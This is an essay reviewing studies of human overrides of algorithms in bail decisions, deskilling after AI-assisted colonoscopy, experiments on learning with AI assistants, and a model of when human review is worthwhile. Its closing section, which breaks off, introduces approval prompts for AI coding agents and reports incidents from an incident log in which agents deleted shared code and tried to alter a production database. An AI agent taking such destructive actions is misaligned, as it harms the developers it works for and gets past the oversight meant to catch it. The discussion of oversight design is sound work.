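After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial on his promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money bail, or keep him in jail. Many courts first give the judge a score from a risk-assessment algorithm. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions use. It adds up points for the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to predict whether he will miss a court date or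 commit a new offence. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may override.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a formula in 1954. In his example, an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Even if the equation is excellent, nobody should rely on it here, because it has no input for broken legs. A bail judge may likewise read that a defendant has threatened a witness, which the defendant's risk score does not reflect.

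A broken leg justifies overriding a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because the injury is easy to verify and almost rules out the trip. Most of what a judge notices is weaker evidence. In their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that judges see relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, but also respond to noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own fatigue. Eren and Mocan linked juvenile court decisions to the local football team's results. Overrides improve decisions only if the benefit of the extra facts outweighs the harm from noise and any bias.

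### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) measured this in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main results as the published abstract.

The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, with 27,503 defendants and 62 judges. The city's own algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of these people and detained 12% of those the algorithm would have released.

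The city is a good place to study overrides for two reasons. The law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions on that basis. The court also ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to judges nearly at random.

Angelova and colleagues had to separate skill from leniency, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she judges risk. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Under this method, a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm performs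 as well as it does.

The following invented example has 100 defendants, of whom the judge releases 80.

| | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 9 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 4 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 10 | unknown |
| Neither releases | 10 | unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 13 in 80, or 16.3%. The algorithm's rate depends on how ten people whom the judge kept in jail would have behaved, which nobody knows. If none of them had misbehaved, the rate would be 9 in 80 (11.3%). If all of them had, it would be 19 in 80 (23.8%). Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the real data, without any assumption about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

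Random assignment of cases makes it possible to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Every judge gets a similar mix of low-scoring defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low scorers and 11.5% of those released misbehave, while another releases 90% and 12% misbehave. Extending the trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 12.5%, or 10 of the 80 low scorers. The algorithm's decisions would therefore have led to 10 cases of misconduct, compared with 13 for the judge who overrode it. Nine of the 10 come from the group that both would release, so only one of the ten people she alone detained would have misbehaved. Four of the ten people she released in their place did.

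Applying the same method to all 100 defendants estimates the results of random release. If the line ends at 15%, releasing 80 defendants at random would lead to 12 cases on average, and this judge did worse than that.

The method relies on extending a line beyond the data, but usually not very far, because at the lower scores at least one judge generally released everybody. When Angelova and colleagues instead stopped at the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

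### How bad the overrides were

In the main estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 69% did worse than releasing defendants at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. On average, the judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The results were similar for missed court dates alone, new arrests alone, and a measure that weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

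The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share is very probably above three quarters. The comparison with random release is much less certain because its standard error is 14 points, which puts the true share anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

The paper's averages show how surprising it would be if most judges did worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. Both rates can be correct only if about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, which would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true rate is that much higher, the two groups were about equally risky.

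Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate among those released. The number of people who misbehaved would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants. Seventeen more people per 100 would have stayed out of jail, which many would consider a good trade-off.

The judges also had few chances to discover a decisive fact that the algorithm didn't account for. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who question the defendant and hear from his lawyer. Doing so might reveal such a fact or just add noise.

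*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), however, reports a randomised trial of the PSA in which showing a judge the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. It also finds that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the score recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

Both findings can be right. The trial compared decisions without adjusting for the cut-off, so a tool with too strict a cut-off would do worse even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by holding the release rate fixed, and they studied an algorithm that the city had developed and updated for its own defendants. A good ranking therefore does not justify following the recommendation unless the cut-off is also right.

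### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as bad overriders if they were at least 90% likely to have done worse than the algorithm, and classed all the others as good. This is a generous definition of a good judge, but the good group still reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the bad group raised it by 3.5 points.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike in the data the algorithm used. Experience, gender, race, party and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with 62 judges and so many characteristics tested, this could easily be due to chance.

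The groups differed in how well they used information that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The additional information therefore helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which is a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people whom a court officer had flagged as a threat or who faced a charge of violence against an adult, although both predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, even though the report had no information about what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often used drug and alcohol treatment,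 supervision and orders to stay away from victims. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

In the four shifts after handling the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while better judges' rate hardly changed. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. The estimates are noisy, and the difference between the two groups of judges falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The drop across all judges is clearer, at 5.4 points, and misconduct among the people they released did not measurably decrease.

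The better judges also tended to be fairer by the study's measure, which is the gap between a judge's release rates for white and non-white defendants who are equally likely to misbehave. Only about a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm.

### When judges follow the recommendation more often

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) studied how many defendants judges release, whereas Angelova and colleagues studied which defendants are released at a given release rate. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, their report for the research organisation RAND, found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70%. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did. The reoffending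 rate among defendants assigned to the two groups was no different, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among the judges who often followed the recommendations.

The RAND comparison counts everyone assigned to a judge, including those she detained, so it largely avoids the selective labels problem. It does assume that the two groups of judges had similar defendants. The extra detention seems to have improved safety very little, which is a little odd, since jailing more people should prevent at least some crimes outside jail. Perhaps the detentions were short, or the disruption of being jailed made people more likely to offend later, or the difference was too small to detect.

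Judges elsewhere are often harsher than the algorithm recommends. In New York City from 2021 to 2023, the tool recommended unconditional release for 77% of people charged with a nonviolent felony, and judges granted it to 42%, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). In a trial in Utah, Imai and colleagues found that seeing the PSA made a modest difference. Judges who did not see it set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who did.

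*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a policy that Kentucky introduced in June 2011. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. The policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Since the predictions stayed the same, the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

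Lenient decisions nevertheless rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to the trend for high-risk cases. Part of this rise came from judges who had been ignoring the predictions, because the policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the predictions in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

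Albright's explanation is that following an official recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this account but do not prove it, since nobody measured blame, and judges may just be deferring to official policy. A theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, models the general case, in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker.

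Incentives may explain many harsh overrides. If a judge detains a harmless person, nobody finds out that it was a mistake, so she isn't blamed for it. A court that wants different overrides may therefore have to change who gets the blame as well as what judges know. Judges can also use the scores selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, reports that judges invoked the scores to legitimise punitive decisions. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the scores changed judges' minds.

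### Abolishing, restricting or explaining overrides

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, abolishing overrides would probably have reduced misconduct without jailing more people, but it would also have discarded what the better judges knew. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Rambachan that suggests a middle course. Using New York data, he found that letting an algorithm decide only where judges made systematic mistakes worked better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether letting the algorithm make every decision was also better depended on how one weighed detention against crime.

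A ban on overrides would also make the algorithm much harder to check. Researchers could estimate its accuracy only because judges disagreed with it and with each other, and so released some people it would have detained. A court that always detained everybody with the top score would never learn how many of them were harmless unless it released some at random, and few politicians would want to defend that policy.

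Letting only the good judges override the algorithm could help, since skill persists, but those judges are hard to identify. A judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone gives her measured rate a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the average judge's shortfall of 2.4 points relative to the algorithm.

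A court would need about 2,750 of a judge's cases to confirm that she was 1.5 points better than the algorithm, the average for the better group. Collecting that many would take 15 years at the average caseload, and a judge who really was that good would still pass the test only about half the time. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges.

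Restricting the grounds for overrides is more practical than restricting individual judges. The 62 judges together made nearly 7,000 overrides, so a court can evaluate one type of override across all judges far sooner than it can evaluate one judge. For example, it could stop judges from detaining people for lack of a telephone number. If a fact such as a court officer's warning proves informative, the designers can add it to the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues recommend this, along with training judges and giving them feedback.

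No study in this literature tests requiring judges to give reasons for overrides. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers the related idea of adding friction when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, and warns that an override may reflect either information the algorithm lacks or a stereotype. A written reason will not always show which, since a judge can find a respectable reason for a decision she has already made. The requirement would also make every override more work, so it would discourage good ones along with bad ones, which is acceptable where nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm.

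Judges' written reasons for overrides would be most useful as data on which grounds tend to be right. It makes sense to require more of them when a judge detains someone against the recommendation, because wrong detentions, unlike wrong releases, don't come to light on their own. Courts would also still have a person accountable for the decision, which some people value for its own sake.

### Misconduct, justice and consistency

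All of this measures how well judges predict misconduct, and one can object that their job is to do justice. The objection has limited force at the bail stage, at least in this city, because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It is much stronger in sentencing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses research on Virginia, where judges relied on a risk tool less over time. If judges had followed the tool strictly, they would have imposed less prison time overall but relatively longer sentences on young defendants, because youth predicts reoffending. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may be predicting badly, or she may think that young people deserve less punishment, in which case it would be wrong to call her override an error.

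Even for bail, the risk of misconduct after release is only part of what matters. Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants whom cash bail would stop from offending from those who would behave well anyway, those who would offend regardless, and those whom bail would make more likely to offend. Two defendants with the same risk score can belong to different groups, so jailing one may do good while jailing the other does not. In the Utah data, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on how much harm one attributes to detention and to crime. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better the PSA looks, because judges who saw it were more lenient.

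A further objection is that the algorithm learns from past decisions. Its designers can observe misconduct only among people whom earlier judges released, and a new arrest reflects where the police patrol as well as what the defendant did. Angelova and colleagues address the missing outcomes by estimating how the algorithm performs on everyone, including people the judges detained. Their method cannot correct for biased policing. If officers arrest people in one neighbourhood for things they overlook in another, an algorithm that predicts arrests will look more accurate than it is. Missed court dates are less affected by this bias, and most judges did worse than the algorithm on that measure too.

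Algorithms are also more consistent than judges, an advantage that misconduct rates don't measure. Judges' release rates in the city ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so a defendant's chance of going to jail could be under 5% or nearly 30%, depending on who was on shift. In the New York data that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges detained additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, instead of simply setting a lower risk threshold for detention.

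Defendants have good reason to want consistency, even apart from accuracy. They can plan around a rule they know, and two people with the same record can expect the same treatment. But if the cut-off is too strict, the algorithm consistently recommends detention for every harmless person above it, whereas inconsistent judges would have released some of them. If the points system is published, defence lawyers can at least check the sums and challenge the cut-off for everyone at once. They cannot do that with a judge whose decision is influenced by the previous night's murder case.

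## Doctors' skill after working with AI in colonoscopy

Angelova and colleagues measured how well judges used their power to override, but not whether years of seeing risk scores had changed the judges. Medicine has better data on that question because some doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them during the procedure. Computer-aided detection software uses AI to analyse the video in real time and mark anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

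The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has an ADR of 28%, however many adenomas each patient has. Patients whose doctors have a higher ADR are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after the examination. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the ADR reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining of the bowel.

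AI may weaken that link, because software can raise the ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas already on the screen, without making the doctor inspect more of the bowel. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial in centres that already performed well, found that the extra adenomas were mostly tiny and that doctors with AI found about as many advanced adenomas as doctors without it. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and that doctors using AI remove 11% to 39% more polyps that are not precancerous. The ADR is therefore a better guide to a doctor's skill when she works without the software.

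### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. The researchers compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after it, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

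| Colonoscopies | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients. Most did worse than before, and only four improved.

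Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking polyps. If they are right, "skill loss" may be a slightly misleading name. A doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, but she could easily get into the habit of waiting for the software to mark polyps, and a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

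### Whether AI caused the fall

The study had no control group, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues argue that having more men and more sedated patients should have raised the ADR, which would make the fall more striking. But in their data the ADR was almost the same with or without sedation, and it differed greatly by age. The doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of those 60 or over.

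Still, age and sex explain little of the difference in ADR. The medians would be consistent with 55% of the earlier patients and 49% of the later ones being 60 or older. If so, the age difference would lower the ADR by about 1.2 points, while the additional men would raise it by about 0.6. The researchers also adjusted for age and sex, and the result barely changed.

Adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences, which may have been large here. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and for more than a third of patients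 they did not know the reason for the examination.

It is also unclear how patients were selected, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period. Such similar numbers would be very unlikely if the study included every eligible procedure, and the study's paper doesn't explain them.

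The size of the fall varied widely. One centre went from 39.7% to 27.6% and another from 29.4% to 21.0%, while the two centres with the lowest starting rates fell by only 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues mention that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it can't easily explain the average fall, because the weakest centres should then have improved. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for about two thirds of the shortfall. There are too few doctors to conclude much about sex, but something particular to a few of them could have produced much of the result.

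Surprisingly, even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. After its introduction, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients without AI and 24.0% overall. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the clinics would have done better never to introduce AI. Randomised trials, however, suggest that AI improves detection. A meta-analysis of 44 trials, which Zhou summarises, found an ADR of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites another, of 28 trials, in which AI raised the ADR by 20% in relative terms and reduced missed adenomas by 55%.

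Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the trials' control groups may already have become worse at unaided colonoscopy from using AI on other days, which would make AI look better than it is. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided work in the same months, but to lower it by 3.1 points compared with the period before AI was introduced. The software wouldn't necessarily make up for a less careful doctor, because it can only mark what the camera shows. Non-randomised studies have also often found no benefit. At Zhou's hospital, the ADR was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it.

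However, the control doctors in the 44 trials would have had to lose eight points on average to explain the entire gain, which is more than the Polish doctors lost. Zhou objects that one would have to check whether the control doctors in each trial had used AI before. Nobody seems to have done this.

The other possibility is that something changed for all the patients. If the people from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors took less care, both of the later rates would be low. The effect of the software would then be the difference between 22.4% and 25.3%, a relative gain of 13%. The margin of error runs from a loss of 6% to a gain of 37%, which includes the 20% gain from the trials. This explanation involves only one cause and is consistent with the trials, so it is probably the better one for much of the fall. The doctors could still have become less attentive as well.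 The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance. Comparing the four centres with Polish clinics that had no AI in the same months would have helped a lot in showing which explanation is right.

### Replies and later studies

The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as bringing the whole lining into view. They compare this with calculators and autopilots, and think it is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. This is a reasonable account of what could happen,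 but they go too far in writing that the Polish study shows it happening. Nobody measured where the doctors' attention went, and the data contain no sign of improvement elsewhere.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may never develop a systematic way of searching if they learn to look for the software's marks. They also point out that the ADR leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another type of precancerous growth, and that AI does little to help doctors find them. Budzyń and two colleagues reply that the effect might well be larger for these lesions. They say their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and they call for proper trials.

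The closest thing to a replication came from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national registry records this without waiting for a laboratory result.

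| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. The inexperienced doctors had on average about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, and improvement from that practice could hide some harm from the software.

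The two studies don't really contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software, as one would expect if the problem is a habit. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors there may have missed mostly small polyps. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with the software than without it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

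A Japanese study led by Taishi Okumura followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who began with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. This is reassuring, but doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so the study can't rule out that they would have improved more without AI.

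Henry and East noticed that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it, which could mean that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. The reply is more convincing, since a doctor would rarely overlook a two-centimetre tumour because the software had drawn a box around something else. Henry and East are right that chance is an unlikely explanation, but that doesn't rule out a difference between the patients.

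*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. That result is a warning, but it comes from four clinics over one winter. Two larger studies did not find the same loss, though they could have missed a modest effect.

### Experiments on learning with an AI assistant

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from that of a change in season or patients, but so far they have used much simpler tasks than colonoscopy. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 American adults online to solve 15 fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem with its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. For the last three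 problems, they removed the assistant without warning.

On those three problems, people who had had access to the assistant solved 57%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The first group's average was 0.45 standard deviations lower (d = −0.45). That group also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for those who had worked alone.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who was bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the assistant. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

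They therefore repeated the experiment with 667 new participants and excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The difference shrank to 71% against 77% (d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89% (d = −0.42). The effect seems to be real, but the corrected figure for fractions is less than half the original.

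How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, these results don't prove that hints are harmless. People who had access to it but never used it solved the most, at 89%. They were probably better at the problems to begin with, since avoiding AI for ten minutes is unlikely to have made so large a difference.

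Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points participants lost for using AI help. Participants put six objects in order using five logical clues and earned one point for each puzzle they solved. In the 20-minute middle phase, some of them could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object, for a deduction of either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The researchers then removed the help and compared how many objects each person placed correctly per minute with their rate in an initial phase without AI.

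| Condition | Requests for help | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

All three groups improved, but people who had cheap help may have learned less. The differences are in the expected order, but the evidence for them is weak. The analysis covered 124 people, and the difference between cheap help and no AI (d of about −0.3) is significant only at a lenient one-sided threshold of 10%. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had AI. Wu and colleagues also found that improvement was correlated with the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help, but not with the number of requests they made.

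We can learn little from either experiment about a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies. The participants were adults doing school-style exercises for a small payment, and in the fraction experiments they earned nothing extra for a correct answer. The researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. People who worked alone also got more practice, which explains at least part of their advantage, and practice matters much less to someone who mastered the task decades ago. The tendency to give up sooner might still carry over to experts, because a colonoscopy depends on patient searching, but that is only an analogy.

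The experiments should be more relevant to trainees, but the few medical results don't show the same harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, though the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. This may be because a chatbot that gives the answer to a fraction problem replaces the student's work, while a box around a polyp also shows a beginner something she overlooked and can learn from. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), a meta-analysis of five trials, calls the effect on later unaided work the priority question for research.

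### How automation can make human checks look useless

A loss of skill also changes the result of any later study of whether human checks are worthwhile. The running example for the break-even rule has 10,000 decisions, a machine error rate of 1% and a false override rate of 1%. Suppose that an uncorrected error does three times the harm of a false override. The reviewer catches 50% of the machine's errors when it is introduced, but only 20% after working with it for some years.

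| | Errors caught | Correct actions spoiled | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| With the reviewer, at first | 50 | 99 | 249 |
| With the reviewer, some years later | 20 | 99 | 339 |

At first, the reviewer reduces harm by 51 units. Some years later, an evaluator finds that she increases it by 39 and recommends abolishing the check. He is right about her current performance, but the machine contributed to her decline. If training could bring her catch rate back to 50%, it would reduce harm by 90 units per 10,000 decisions, and the check would be beneficial again. Abolishing the check would make the mistake hard to discover, because soon nobody would be left with a catch rate above 20%.

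The fall to 20% is an assumption, and no one has measured a fall that large in professionals. But much smaller losses cause the same problem if the check was barely worthwhile to begin with. An evaluator can guard against this by including some reviewers who have not worked with the machine, or by using measurements from before it was introduced. If those reviewers don't outperform the machine either, the case for abolishing the check is much stronger.

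### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most commonly proposed remedy is regular work without automation, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees. No trial has tested whether this practice preserves skill.

In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, and their unaided detection of adenomas still fell. Either the fall had little to do with AI, or unaided work alone doesn't prevent it. Unaided work may not be enough because a doctor who misses an adenoma without AI never finds out. Practice would probably do more good if someone checked the result, for example by running the AI on the recording afterwards.

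If AI raises the ADR by eight percentage points, as in the 44 trials, then on unaided days about eight in every 100 patients leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Most of these adenomas would be tiny, but practising on simulators and recorded videos avoids the problem entirely, so hospitals should try them first.

A second remedy is to have doctors make their own judgement before they see the AI's output. This is easy with a single X-ray, because the software can hide its result until the doctor has recorded hers. It is harder in a colonoscopy, where the doctor searches a moving image and the software draws boxes around possible polyps as she goes. She could inspect the bowel once alone and then again with AI, but one inspection already takes about ten minutes. Delaying each box by a second or two would add less time, though some polyps might leave the view before they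 are marked.

The evidence that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice preserves skill is indirect. The idea fits the results for people who asked for hints and for those who worked longer alone, but those people chose to do so. Randomised experiments have tested related measures. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues summarise, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, and a version that guided them like a tutor partly reduced the harm. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested ways of making people think before relying on AI, including having them decide before they saw its advice. Such measures can reduce overreliance, but that result doesn't show how well people later work without AI. In the logic puzzles, making help more expensive halved the number of requests without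 clearly improving learning. Even if judging first preserves skill, it may not teach people when to overrule the AI, and it doesn't guarantee good decisions. In all seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, the clinicians gave their own diagnosis first, and in four of them the final decisions were still worse than the AI's.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Without such audits, nobody would notice a loss of skill, though the audits don't prevent one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the clinic switches the software on and as many from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first three months, so auditing one of them would take about five years for each set. A clinic with 200 colonoscopies a quarter could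 collect each set in about one year.

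## Approval of an AI coding agent's actions by people or by software

People who supervise an AI coding agent may answer hundreds of approval requests in a day, and they are expected to notice the rare harmful action. By comparison, doctors who perform colonoscopies expect to find something abnormal in about a quarter of their patients.

A coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out programming tasks by itself. When a developer types a request such as "fix the login bug", the agent reads the code, edits files, runs commands on the developer's computer and checks the results, continuing until it has a solution. The same access that lets it run a test can let it delete files or change a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of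 code, and another tried to alter a production database.

The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, in which the agent shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no before running it. The user's catch rate is the share of dangerous commands they reject, and their false override rate is the share of harmless commands they reject.

### Replacing the user with a second model

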